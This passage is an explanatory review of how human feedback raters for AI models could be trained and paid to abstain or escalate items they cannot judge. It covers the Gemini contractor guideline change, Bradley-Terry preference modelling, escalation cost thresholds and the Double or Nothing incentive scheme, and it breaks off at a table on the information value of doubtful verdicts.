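# Training human feedback providers to abstain or escalate when they are out of their depth

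## What raters are asked to judge, and what it means to be out of one's depth

AI developers train their models partly on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters score a model's outputs or say which of two is better, and the developer uses those verdicts to steer the model towards outputs that people prefer. Developers also use ratings to measure how well a model is doing. Some raters are crowd workers or contractors at outsourcing firms, and others are specialists with degrees in the subject, but all of them will at some point face an output they cannot assess, such as a proof in a field they never studied. One proposal is to train raters to notice when this happens and then either abstain (give no verdict) or escalate (send the item to an expert or some other named check). The alternatives are to take a verdict from every rater on every item and deal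 with the errors statistically, or to use software to assign items to raters in advance.

In December 2024 Google moved from something like the first policy to something like the second. Contractors at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic, who rated answers from Google's Gemini models, had been supposed to skip any prompt they lacked the critical expertise to rate, such as one on coding or mathematics. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a contractor with no scientific background, who could skip a niche question about cardiology. The new guideline, which TechCrunch saw in internal documents and Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes, was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Contractors now had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a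 note that they did not know the field. They could still skip a prompt if a large part of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and rating it required a special consent form.

One contractor objected that skipping was surely meant "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". This is the main argument for escalation, but it assumes that skipped prompts did reach someone better. The old guideline, as the press quoted it, told raters to skip but did not specify a next step.

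*Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (Android Authority, 2024) quotes a reply from Google spokesperson Shira McNamara. She said that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help measure how well the systems work. Google also told Engadget that the change need not affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters would judge only what they understood, and pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had just released for checking answers against source material.

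The part about style is fair, since someone who knows no cardiology can still see that an answer ignores the question or stops halfway through a sentence. "In aggregate" is less reassuring. Google's search engine has about 16,000 raters of its own, according to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026). No single score moves a page, but Google uses the scores together to test and train its rankings. This shows how a rating can have no direct effect and still matter, though Google may use Gemini ratings differently. Averaging also helps only with errors that point in different directions. If most non-specialists like the same wrong answer because it sounds confident, it will still get a high average rating.

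A rule like this affects many people. The Nation (2025) printed an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contracting firms, including GlobalLogic. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, quotes a 404 Media report that OpenAI has thousands of contractors improving its models.

### How a comparison becomes a training signal

Raters usually see two outputs for the same prompt and say which is better. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, says the main reason for using comparisons is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one themselves. Lambert also points out that the chosen output is often not correct, only better than the alternative. Both outputs may therefore be wrong, and the rater must decide which is less wrong, which can take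 more knowledge than recognising a right answer.

No developer can put a human in front of every output a model produces during training. Instead the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' verdicts, and uses its scores as the target when training the first. The standard link between verdicts and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning the results of pairwise contests into ratings:

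P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two outputs. In words, the chance that a rater prefers A is A's share of the total, once each score has gone through the exponential function. Only the gap between the scores matters, which is easier to see in the equivalent form

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

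A gap of zero gives a 50% chance, a gap of one gives 73%, and a gap of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' verdicts as probable as possible under the formula.

Suppose 100 raters compare the same two outputs and 70 prefer A. The best-fitting gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85 in A's favour. The gap is the same whether all 100 raters understood the subject and differed on a close call, or the 30 were specialists who had spotted a dangerous mistake in A and the 70 simply liked its layout. The formula has no term for who gave a verdict or whether they were equipped to judge, so anyone who wants to use that information has to collect it alongside the verdict.

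### What puts a rater out of their depth

A rater is out of their depth on an item when they lack the knowledge, time or tools to judge it better than they could from its surface features alone. Surface features are those anyone can see without understanding the content, such as length, formatting, a confident tone or citations. Because these features carry some information, a rater who relies on them will often be right and may not notice that they are missing something.

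The most obvious way for raters to be out of their depth is to lack relevant knowledge. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers ask people to rate the harmfulness of technical text about nuclear reactors or software exploits, and that these people may have no basis for judging how much harm it could do. In one dataset of harm ratings, they found prompts with the same meaning but different wording whose ratings differed by as much as 100 points on a 100-point scale. They attribute these differences more to salient wording than to ignorance, and such wording might sway a well-informed rater too.

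Raters' judgements also depend on how much time they spend reading. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which studied how raters read while comparing outputs, found that they tend to skip the later part of a response, especially in the one they go on to reject. Reading less was not associated with more disagreement between raters in that dataset, so skipping does not prove poor judgement, and many bad answers can be recognised early. But a rater who stops halfway will miss an error in the last paragraph, even if they know enough to recognise it.

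*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest recent open dataset of human comparisons, from the chip company NVIDIA. Its raters could check facts with a public search engine and sources outside paywalls, but they could not use language models. A physicist working under those rules is less able to check an answer than the same physicist at their own desk with journal access. Some raters break rules of this kind. According to the report Schwartz quotes, multiple OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do the work, although they may have wanted to work faster rather than get help with hard items.

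The same rater can be in their depth on one item and out of it on the next, or out of their depth on an item they could have judged with ten more minutes. Qualifications do not remove the problem. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, a 2026 paper on how raters respond to references in scientific answers, notes that even experts fall back on lazy or heuristic assessments of citation quality. It adds that people who collect comparisons often leave the criteria unspecified, especially when the raters are experts, because they don't think it is their place to tell experts what to look for.

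Some verdicts are uninformative even though the rater is not out of their depth, and an expert would not improve them. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of rating a routine greeting, where the rater has no real preference but must enter a number anyway. They also describe raters who disagree because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, though each is clear about their own view. *Tracing How Annotators Think* calls it a difficult question whether disagreement stems from differing opinions, low confidence or uneven quality of work. A project therefore can't tell from the disagreements which verdicts came from people out of their depth. The simplest remedy is to give raters a way to report when they are.

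### Tie, doubt, abstention and escalation

Suppose three raters compare two answers to the question of whether a patient on blood thinners may take a common painkiller. A pharmacist who checks both and finds them equally good records a tie. A nurse who thinks the first answer is probably safer, but is far from sure, gives a low-confidence verdict. A history teacher who says they don't know which is better abstains. If the teacher also sends the pair to the pharmacist, they have escalated it.

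If asked for the probability that one answer is better, the pharmacist and the teacher might both say "fifty-fifty". The pharmacist would mean that the answers are equally good, while the teacher would mean that they can't tell which is better. The nurse's case raises a second problem. A rater can be certain that one answer is slightly better, or can suspect that one is much better without being sure which. The second situation is common on medical questions, because one of the answers may contain a mistake that could kill someone. Most interfaces offer a single scale from "slightly better" to "much better", which measures the size of the difference. Raters who have no other way to express doubt will tend to choose "slightly better".

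Older interfaces openly merged these responses. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) asked crowd workers to watch pairs of short clips, of simulated robots walking or of video games, and pick the clip that showed more progress towards the goal. The middle option, "equal", was for clips that performed similarly, but the instructions also allowed raters to choose it when they could not decide. The system stored both responses as (0.5, 0.5), against (1, 0) or (0, 1) for a clear choice, so nobody could tell them apart afterwards. Yuan and colleagues did try to keep raters from being out of their depth by requiring those who judged the Atari games to play them for at least ten minutes first.

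Raters' doubt tended to be lost at a later stage. Lambert describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that had no midpoint for a tie. Raters could show how strongly they preferred one output, but the developers reduced each answer to a win or loss before training the reward model, so a hesitant preference counted as much as a strong one. Five-point scales do include a tie, as does Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots. But people who can't tell which output is better will also choose a tie, which makes their answers indistinguishable from those of people who judged the outputs equal.

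It is hard to know how far the leading developers have moved on from this. As of 2026, Lambert writes, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and he names the HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent releases. One of these, HelpSteer3-Preference, contains more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Each rater chose among six grades, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with no tie. A seventh option, "Neither response is valid", let raters reject both responses, which is different from abstaining. Wang and colleagues removed any comparison on which even one rater chose it. Ties arose only when the team averaged the three scores that agreed most and rounded the result, so two votes of "slightly better" for one response and one for the other came out at zero.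 The team left ties out when training the reward model.

This project did much of what abstention would do by sorting people and tasks beforehand. Raters in the science pool needed a relevant degree, those in the coding pool had worked as software engineers, and those in the multilingual pool were fluent in the language. The guidelines then told raters to flag certain tasks and leave them unrated. Raters outside the coding pool had to flag anything that required writing or understanding non-trivial code, and those in the English-language pools had to flag tasks that required fluency in another language. Everyone had to flag requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, but that rule is listed with the ones on copyrighted and unsafe content and seems to reflect legal caution more than concern about the rater's competence.

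These flags all describe the task, so a biologist in the science pool cannot use them to report that a question about quantum field theory is beyond their expertise. The six grades do not reliably convey this either, since different workforces seem to use them differently. Raters from one vendor, Scale AI, mostly gave firm verdicts, while those from another, Translated, who handled the multilingual tasks, clustered around "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality. If training explains the difference, "slightly better" means different things at the two vendors.

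UrduMMLU, a 2026 test of Urdu language understanding, comes closer to separating the responses, although its raters were checking answers to multiple-choice questions rather than comparing outputs. They could choose an option marked unsure or skip. They could also flag faults in the question itself, with or without choosing an answer, which distinguished faulty questions from those the rater couldn't answer. For cases that stayed unresolved, they could email an administrator, which is a modest form of escalation but gives raters a specific next step.

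Ghafouri and colleagues similarly advise developers to include "unsure" or "cannot judge" options in comparisons, track how often raters use them, and not penalise anyone for doing so. A high rate may reflect ambiguous items or unclear criteria rather than a fault in the raters. The two labels would be better as separate buttons, though, because the nurse's "unsure" gives information about the answers and the history teacher's "cannot judge" does not.

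Google's revised rule doesn't fit neatly into any of the four responses, because it asks raters to judge the part they understand and add a note warning that they didn't understand the rest. This can work quite well on a form that rates different qualities separately. HelpSteer3-Preference raters, for example, also scored correctness, clarity and verbosity, and on such a form a non-specialist could score clarity and verbosity and leave correctness blank. If the form only asks which answer is better, the rater has to compare whole answers based on the parts they understood, and the note helps only if someone reads it before using the rating.

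### Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

Raters can only decide well when to abstain if they have some sense of when they are likely to be wrong. Psychologists split that sense into two abilities, calibration and metacognitive sensitivity. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applies both to language models, but the ideas come from research on people. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy, so a well-calibrated rater's verdicts given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right verdicts from their wrong ones. Someone can have either without the other. In the paper's example, a person who says 100% whenever they are right and 99% whenever they are wrong has perfect sensitivity but very poor calibration.

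Now take two invented raters who each judge 100 comparisons and get 70 of them right.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence when right | 70% | 95% |
| Confidence when wrong | 70% | 85% |
| Average confidence | 70% | 92% |
| Verdicts kept if the rater abstains below 90% | 0 | 70 |
| Errors among the verdicts kept | 0 | 0 |

Rater A is perfectly calibrated but gives every verdict 70% confidence, so abstention can't separate A's errors from the correct verdicts. A cut-off at or below 70% keeps all 100 verdicts, including the 30 errors, and a higher one discards all 100. Rater B is overconfident by 22 points on average, but a 90% cut-off removes all of B's errors and keeps every correct verdict.

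Abstention therefore needs sensitivity, and calibration only helps the project choose the cut-off. A manager who took B's figures at face value might tell raters to abstain when their confidence is below 80%, and B would never abstain. To find a better threshold, the manager would have to compare B's stated confidence with B's results on gold items, which are items with a known right answer mixed into the ordinary work.

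Sensitivity is hard to measure because it depends on skill at the task. A cardiologist comparing answers about the heart knows more than a layperson, which helps both in choosing an answer and in sensing whether the choice was sound. The cardiologist's confidence will therefore usually separate right from wrong better, even if the two are equally self-aware. Psychologists correct for this with a measure called meta-d′. It builds on d′, which measures how well a person tells two kinds of item apart, in units of standard deviation. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings the person gave. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ shows how much of the available information went into the confidence judgement, and a ratio of one means all of it. Servajean and Servajean caution that recent work disputes whether the ratio is wholly independent of skill at the task, or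 of a general lean towards high or low confidence. Uncorrected sensitivity may matter more to someone running a rating project, who needs to know how many errors a cut-off removes, whatever the reason.

Real raters are messier than A or B. Suppose a third rater also gets 70 out of 100 comparisons right, but only 40 of the comparisons fall within their field. They get 38 of those 40 right, but only 32 of the other 60, which is barely better than chance. They report 90% confidence on the first group and 75% on the second. If they abstain whenever their confidence is below 80%, accuracy on the remaining verdicts rises from 70% to 95%, and 28 of the 30 errors disappear. The project also loses 32 correct verdicts and has to find another judge for 60 comparisons. The two remaining errors are confident errors, meaning wrong verdicts the rater felt sure about, and an abstention button will not catch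 them.

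## The case for letting raters decline and pass items on

A rater who has to answer every comparison will sometimes enter a verdict they know is a guess. The project stores the guess just like an informed verdict, though the rater could easily have told the two apart. The main reason to let raters decline items or pass them on is to capture this knowledge, which only the rater has.

Survey researchers ran into this problem decades ago. Ghafouri and colleagues trace it to a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People with no opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey dramatically changes the spread of answers.

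Something similar happens when people rate AI outputs. In PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot responses, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person scored an identical exchange on different occasions and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They judged that 25 of these cases did not reflect a real preference. In one of the 25, a rater gave a routine greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100, any of which would have looked normal by itself.

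Such answers did not cancel out in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. The less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's view of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A manager could not have identified these raters beforehand, because demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural measures explained almost none of the variation in consistency. That strengthens the case for asking raters about their own doubts, although inconsistent raters may not be aware of any. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing such ratings produces a better reward model.

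When people can decline, their choices also provide information about the items. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026) uses a dataset in which ten people sorted 2,999 consumer complaints by product and could leave any complaint unlabelled. The share each person labelled ranged from about 75% to about 97%. People labelled 97.2% of the tenth of complaints that were easiest for a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) and 82.7% of the hardest tenth, so they were about six times as likely to decline the hardest complaints as the easiest. This doesn't prove that the missing labels would have been wrong, since the paper replaced the labels people did give with benchmark answers and tested only the pattern of abstention. But it is what one would expect if people decline because an item is hard rather than because they are bored.

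### When to escalate

Being unsure is not enough reason to escalate, because experts cost money and make mistakes too. Suppose a wrong verdict costs the project L, sending an item to an expert costs c, and the expert errs with probability e. A rater whose chance of being right is p can answer, which costs the project L(1 − p) on average, or escalate, which costs the fee plus the expert's own expected errors, c + Le. Escalating is cheaper when

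L(1 − p) > c + Le

and dividing by L and rearranging gives the cut-off:

p < 1 − c/L − e

Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of L = 10, escalating an item carries a loss of c = 2, and escalated items are still answered wrongly with probability e = 0.05. The expected loss from escalating is then 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.5, and the cut-off is 1 − 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.75. A rater with a 60% chance of being right should pass the item on, because answering has an expected loss of 4. If the rater's chance of being right is 90%, the expected loss from answering is only 1, so escalating would add 1.5.

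This extends Chow's rule, a 1970 rule for when a classifier should withhold an answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two categories. If an error carries a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of c, the classifier should answer only when its best answer has a probability above 1 − c. Chow's rule has no term for expert error because nobody else has to answer a rejected item. Research on software that hands cases to people adds that term. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), for example, the loss for handing over a case can be a weight multiplied by the expert's error, plus a fixed amount, which has the same form as Le + c.

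To follow the rule, a rater only has to know whether their chance of being right is above or below the cut-off, not its precise value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that, with a cut-off of 0.8, it doesn't matter whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96. Mistakes close to the cut-off also do little harm. With the figures above, a rater with a 70% chance of being right who answers instead of declining raises the expected loss from 2.5 to 3, while one with a 50% chance raises it to 5.

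The cut-off moves a good deal with the stakes and with the quality of the expert.

| Situation | L | c | e | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| A wrong verdict is very costly | 100 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| A wrong verdict matters little | 4 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| The expert struggles too | 10 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

A rater choosing between two outputs can expect to be right half the time by tossing a coin, so a rater told to escalate only when their confidence is below 0.45 should never escalate. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, likewise notes that software should always answer if the penalty for rejecting is too high.

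According to *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), whether one model should pass an input to another depends on the difference between the two models' chances of being right on that input. A rater who feels lost may be looking at a question that the expert couldn't answer either, and escalating it then helps very little. A good escalation policy therefore depends on some knowledge of what the expert can do, which the rater often lacks. It also requires a value for L, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much harm one wrong comparison among tens of thousands does. In practice, a project might set two or three cut-offs, with a high one for medical answers and a low one for poems.

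The calculation applies only if someone else receives the skipped item. If nobody does, as may have happened under Google's old rule for Gemini raters, the project loses a verdict and gains nothing in return.

### Paying for honest abstention

Raters also need a reason to follow the rule. If a project pays only for completed items, a rater who skips loses money and so has a reason to guess. If it pays the same for a skip as for an answer, the easiest way to earn is to skip everything. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) presents a bonus that avoids both problems.

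The project chooses a confidence threshold T and hides gold items at random among the ordinary ones. Each rater starts with a small bonus. For each gold item, the project multiplies the bonus by 1/T for a right answer, by 0 for a wrong one, and by 1 for a skip. In Shah and Zhou's example, T is 1/2, there are three gold items, and the maximum bonus is 80 cents. The bonus starts at 10 cents, doubles with each right answer, and drops to zero if any answer is wrong.

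Now set T at 0.75, to match the escalation cut-off above, with three gold items and a maximum bonus of $1.28. The starting bonus is 128 × 0.75³ = 54 cents, and each right answer multiplies it by 4/3. Consider one gold item, with the bonus still at 54 cents:

- A rater who is 60% confident has a 60% chance of raising the bonus to 72 cents and a 40% chance of losing it. Answering is worth 0.6 × 72 = 43 cents on average, against 54 for skipping, so they should skip.
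- A rater who is 90% confident can expect 0.9 × 72 = 65 cents from answering, so they should answer.

Answering multiplies the expected bonus by p/T, so it raises the bonus only when p is above T. Because the scores multiply, the best choice on one item doesn't depend on how the others went, assuming the rater's chances on different items are independent. Raters can't see which items are gold, so to maximize their expected bonus they should treat every item as if it were. Since the expected bonus rises with p, a rater who answers gains by choosing the output they think is better.

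Losing everything over one mistake looks harsh, and it is natural to look for something milder. Shah and Zhou proved that nothing milder will do if the scheme is also to satisfy a modest condition, which they call the no-free-lunch axiom: a rater who answers at least one gold item and gets every answered one wrong must receive the minimum payment. Their proof starts with a rater whose confidence is exactly T. Answering and skipping must be worth the same to this rater, or the switch from one to the other would happen at the wrong point. So, whatever happened on the other gold items,

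T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = (pay if skipped)

If the minimum payment is zero, the axiom gives no pay to a rater who gets one gold item wrong and skips the rest. If the rater answers a second item instead of skipping it, the right-hand side of the equation is still zero. Payments can't be negative, so both terms on the left must be zero too, and a rater with one wrong answer and one right answer also gets nothing. By the same argument for each further item, any wrong answer must reduce the bonus to zero. If no answer is wrong, the "pay if wrong" term is zero, so a right answer must pay 1/T times as much as a skip. This is the multiplication rule, so it is the only payment rule that satisfies both requirements.

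A project that drops the axiom can use a gentler scheme that adds up rewards item by item. With three gold items and the same $1.28 maximum, it would pay a third of the maximum for each right answer, 75% of that amount for each skip and nothing for an error. Raters would still benefit from answering only when they are more than 75% confident, but the scheme pays far more to people who contribute nothing.

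| Behaviour on three gold items | Additive bonus | Double or Nothing |
|---|---|---|
| All right | $1.28 | $1.28 |
| Skips everything | $0.96 | $0.54 |
| Guesses everything at random | $0.64 | $0.16 (average) |

With ten gold items, a person who skips everything would get 96 cents under the additive scheme but only 7 cents under Shah and Zhou's. A random guesser's average under Shah and Zhou's scheme would fall to about a tenth of a cent. They prove that no other scheme with the right incentives pays random guessers less.

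Shah and Zhou also show that the incentive works only if a rater who skips every item earns more than the minimum. Otherwise, a rater who was unsure of every item would have nothing to lose by guessing at one. Double or Nothing pays rather little for skipping. With ten gold items, a rater who knew four answers and honestly skipped six would earn 23 cents out of a possible $1.28. A generalist who is candid about their limits would earn little unless their fixed pay was decent or the project gave them more items they could judge.

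Shah and Zhou extend the scheme to several levels of confidence. In one of their tasks, workers could mark an answer "absolutely sure" or "moderately sure", or choose "I don't know". An "absolutely sure" answer multiplied the bonus by 1.5 if it was right and cut it to zero if it was wrong. A "moderately sure" answer multiplied the bonus by 1.4 if right and halved it if wrong. Workers therefore get the highest expected bonus by choosing "I don't know" below about 56% confidence, "moderately sure" from there to 83%, and "absolutely sure" above that. A form like this would let the nurse who leans towards one answer give a low-confidence verdict while the history teacher gives none.

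### The worker experiments

Shah and Zhou tested the scheme on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, between June and October 2013. The nine tasks all had definite answers and included naming dog breeds in 85 photographs, matching 126 flags to continents, and transcribing licence plates, blurry text or short audio clips. For each task, 35 workers used an ordinary form, 35 a form with a skip option and the multiplying bonus, and 35 the version with confidence levels, for a total of 945 completed worksheets. Workers needed at least 100 previous tasks and a 95% approval rate to take part.

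In the simplest task, workers looked at 21 photographs and said whether each showed the Golden Gate Bridge. Three of the photographs were gold items. Workers with the ordinary form earned 5 cents for each gold item they got right. Those with the skip option started with a bonus of 5.9 cents, which grew by half with each right answer and disappeared with a wrong one. The threshold was therefore 67%. In the other tasks, a right answer doubled or tripled the bonus, for thresholds of 50% or 33%.

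Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and total spending was about the same or lower in most tasks. Skipping also leaves fewer answers, so Shah and Zhou checked whether accuracy still improved when they combined workers' answers. For the five multiple-choice tasks, they repeatedly drew groups of 3 to 11 workers and took a majority vote. The version with skipping had a lower error rate in most cases, and in many of them its error rate was at most half that of the ordinary version.

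This is good evidence that the whole package works on simple questions. It is weaker evidence for the payment formula, because workers with the ordinary form had no skip button. Some of the improvement may have come from the button, or from the warning that one mistake would cost them the bonus. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary and say that workers who meet a scheme for a few minutes, for a few cents, won't follow its logic exactly. They would not expect moderate changes in the amounts to make much difference. They argue for the exact formula because, in the long run, people have time to look for ways to game the scheme.

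Some of the improvement may have come from people skipping hard questions. In a later test on speech clips, *Millionaire* (2018) found very few wrong answers under skip-based pay because most people skipped the difficult clips and answered several easy ones. The paper proposes giving workers hints instead, which produced more correct answers than skipping on all three of its tasks. Skipping is still useful if someone better placed then transcribes the difficult clips. In their conclusion, Shah and Zhou similarly propose using the pattern of skips to find the hard questions and send them to an expert or to more non-experts.

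### When an "unsure" option saves money

A project that pays for skips gets fewer verdicts for its money. Whether the better verdicts make up for this depends on the crowd, and Ding and Zhou (2016) worked out the conditions in *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option*. They consider a project that gives questions with two possible answers to randomly drawn workers, combines their answers by majority vote, and pays the same for every response, including "unsure".

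If the average worker is right with probability μ, the number of workers needed for a reliable majority grows roughly in proportion to 1/(2μ − 1)². The closer the average is to a coin toss, the more workers it takes to find the signal. Now suppose only workers with an accuracy of at least T answer, and that they make up a share η of the crowd. The number needed then grows in proportion to 1/((2T − 1)²η). So the option saves money, roughly, when

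(2T − 1)² × η > (2μ − 1)²

Suppose a project puts a question about quantum field theory to a crowd in which one person in ten is a physicist with 95% accuracy and the rest guess with 50% accuracy. The number of people it needs is roughly inversely proportional to (2 × accuracy − 1)² times the share who answer. If everyone answers, average accuracy is 54.5% and this product is 0.09² = 0.0081. If only the physicists answer, it is 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.081, so the project needs about a tenth as many people, even though it pays nine out of ten of them to say they are unsure. Abstaining doesn't help if everyone is 70% accurate, because an accuracy threshold above 70% leaves nobody to answer and a lower one filters nobody out.

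The option therefore helps most when ability varies widely, as it often does on specialist questions. If the formula shows only a narrow advantage, however, the option may not actually reduce the cost, because the formula omits constant factors that count against it and Ding and Zhou compare upper limits on the cost rather than the cost itself.

The calculation above also assumed that the physicists answer and the others don't. Real workers act on their confidence instead, so Ding and Zhou have to assume that confidence rises with ability. They add a short entrance test in which each worker must get a few gold items right, which removes some of the weakest. They tested this only in simulations, where one gold item per worker was enough. They simulated three crowds, each with an average accuracy of 52% but a different spread. The unsure option beat plain majority voting in all three, and by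 more when the spread was wider.

### Where the payment scheme is weak

Double or Nothing assumes that raters maximise their average earnings, but most people dislike losing money more than they like gaining it. In the earlier example, a rater with a 54-cent bonus who answers a gold item stands to gain 18 cents or lose 54. Geng, Li and Varshney (2019), in *Prospect Theory Based Crowdsourcing for Classification in the Presence of Spammers*, worked out how such a person would behave under Shah and Zhou's payment. Prospect theory is Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. In it, losses weigh more than equal gains, each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before, and people exaggerate small probabilities while playing down large ones. Geng and colleagues find that a rater with confidence t will answer when

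t/(1 − t) > (βT/(1 − T))^(δ/α)

where β measures how much more losses weigh than gains, δ how quickly extra money loses its appeal, and α how far the person distorts probabilities. If all three equal one, the rule reduces to answering when t is above T.

In earlier experiments, the average values were β = 2.25, δ = 0.88 and α = 0.69. With T = 0.75, the bracket is 2.25 × 3 = 6.75, and raising it to the power 0.88/0.69 gives about 11.4. The rater therefore answers only above 11.4/12.4, or about 92% confidence. Loss aversion alone would raise the cut-off from 75% to 87%, and the other two effects raise it to 92%. The rater who is 90% confident should answer but now skips, so the project pays for an expert it didn't need.

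In principle a project could correct for this. Under the same formula, setting T at about 0.51, so that a right answer nearly doubles the bonus, would make the average person behave as if the threshold were 0.75. But people differ in how they weigh losses, so no single setting can suit everyone. Shah and Zhou have a version of their payment for people who don't simply maximise average earnings, but it requires the project to know how each rater values money. They also argue that crowd workers have good reason to maximise average earnings, because they do tens or hundreds of small tasks a day and their earnings soon approach the average. This seems fair for people who do the work full-time, but less so for a doctor who rates a dozen answers one evening. Extra caution isn't always harmful, either. In some of Geng and colleagues' simulations, a crowd with these biases classified items more accurately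 than a perfectly rational one, because the answers people did give were better. However, the simulations' parameters come from general studies of choice rather than from raters.

The supply of gold items is a more serious problem. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that gold items for comparisons must have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary items. They select the comparisons for which a reward model's predictions are most certain, and suggest having experts check the selection. On most of the six datasets they examined, the reward model's predictions matched human raters' choices for over 90% of the most certain tenth of comparisons. They also tested the approach with 90 participants recruited through Prolific. Those who got every gold item right were more accurate on the remaining items than those who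 missed one, and this gap was wider than the gap between those who passed and failed the usual attention checks, such as "Please select the first option".

Items chosen this way are good for catching careless raters, but they are probably easy, since the reward model and most people agree about them. A rater who knows no cardiology could pass them all and still be unable to judge the cardiology items. Easy gold items also weaken the incentive to skip. Shah and Zhou's proof depends on drawing gold items at random from the whole batch. If only easy items are gold, a rater who notices this can guess freely on the hard ones, because those never affect the bonus. To restore the incentive, the project needs hard gold items, which require the same experts whose time it was trying to save.

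Adding more gold items also helps less than one might expect. Liu and colleagues show that when a bonus depends on passing a test, raters who are sure of passing can reduce their effort until they are only just good enough to pass. The result therefore stays uncertain for much longer than ordinary statistics would predict.

Escalation can supply some of the missing items, since a project can reuse any comparison an expert has settled as a gold item for other raters. But experts make mistakes. If each expert answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, a set of ten gold items will contain at least one wrong answer about 40% of the time, and under Double or Nothing a rater who got all ten right would then lose the whole bonus. The scheme is therefore a poor fit for comparisons on which experts disagree, and a project that had to use such items would probably do better with the additive bonus.

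Ding and Zhou suggest a payment that needs no gold items. A rater gets T for choosing "unsure", 1 for an answer that matches the majority and 0 for one that doesn't. This rewards raters for predicting the majority's answer, even when that answer is wrong. A specialist who spots a dangerous mistake in the answer everyone else prefers would earn nothing for pointing it out, and would do better to choose "unsure".

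Even with plenty of good gold items, raters can respond to the bonus based only on how accurate they think they are. Suppose a rater feels 90% sure on a group of items but is right on only 60% of them. With T at 0.75, they expect each answer to multiply their bonus by 1.2 on average, so they answer, but the true figure is 0.8. With the costs used earlier, each of these answers also costs the project 4 on average, compared with 2.5 for escalating. A rater who is right 90% of the time but feels only 60% sure will skip items they should have answered.

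Shah and Zhou acknowledge that assuming workers know their own confidence is an idealisation. In one set of simulations, they let each worker's true accuracy vary around the stated figure, and skipping still reduced errors by about as much as before. But the variation was random, and workers were about as likely to underrate as to overrate themselves. The simulations did not cover a crowd in which most workers are overconfident.

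An overconfident rater loses money under this scheme and so has a reason to become more cautious. To do that, they would need to know which of their answers were wrong, but they can learn from a bonus of zero only that at least one was.

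## The case for collecting every rating

A project can ask raters for a verdict on every item and deal with bad verdicts afterwards, so that it doesn't rely on raters knowing their own limits. Supporters argue that a doubtful verdict still contains some information, that errors cancel out when there are enough verdicts, and that raters who can opt out will do so to avoid work.

Anthropic took roughly this approach in 2022, when it trained an assistant to be helpful and harmless. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) recounts that the company banned a few workers whose work was very poor, but otherwise did not filter people by how often they agreed with others or by any other direct measure of quality. Its researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as good a return as a smaller dataset they had checked more thoroughly. Ghafouri and colleagues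 criticize this approach but accept part of the argument. They write that if someone would choose A over B in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference, and a developer can defend training on it.

### What a doubtful verdict is worth

Suppose one of two outputs is better and nobody knows beforehand which. Finding out for certain provides one bit of information. A verdict that is right with probability p, and equally likely to err in either direction, provides

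information in bits = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Chance that the verdict is right | Bits | Verdicts needed to match one at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 60% | 0.03 | about 18 |
| 75% | 0.19 | about 3 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1 |

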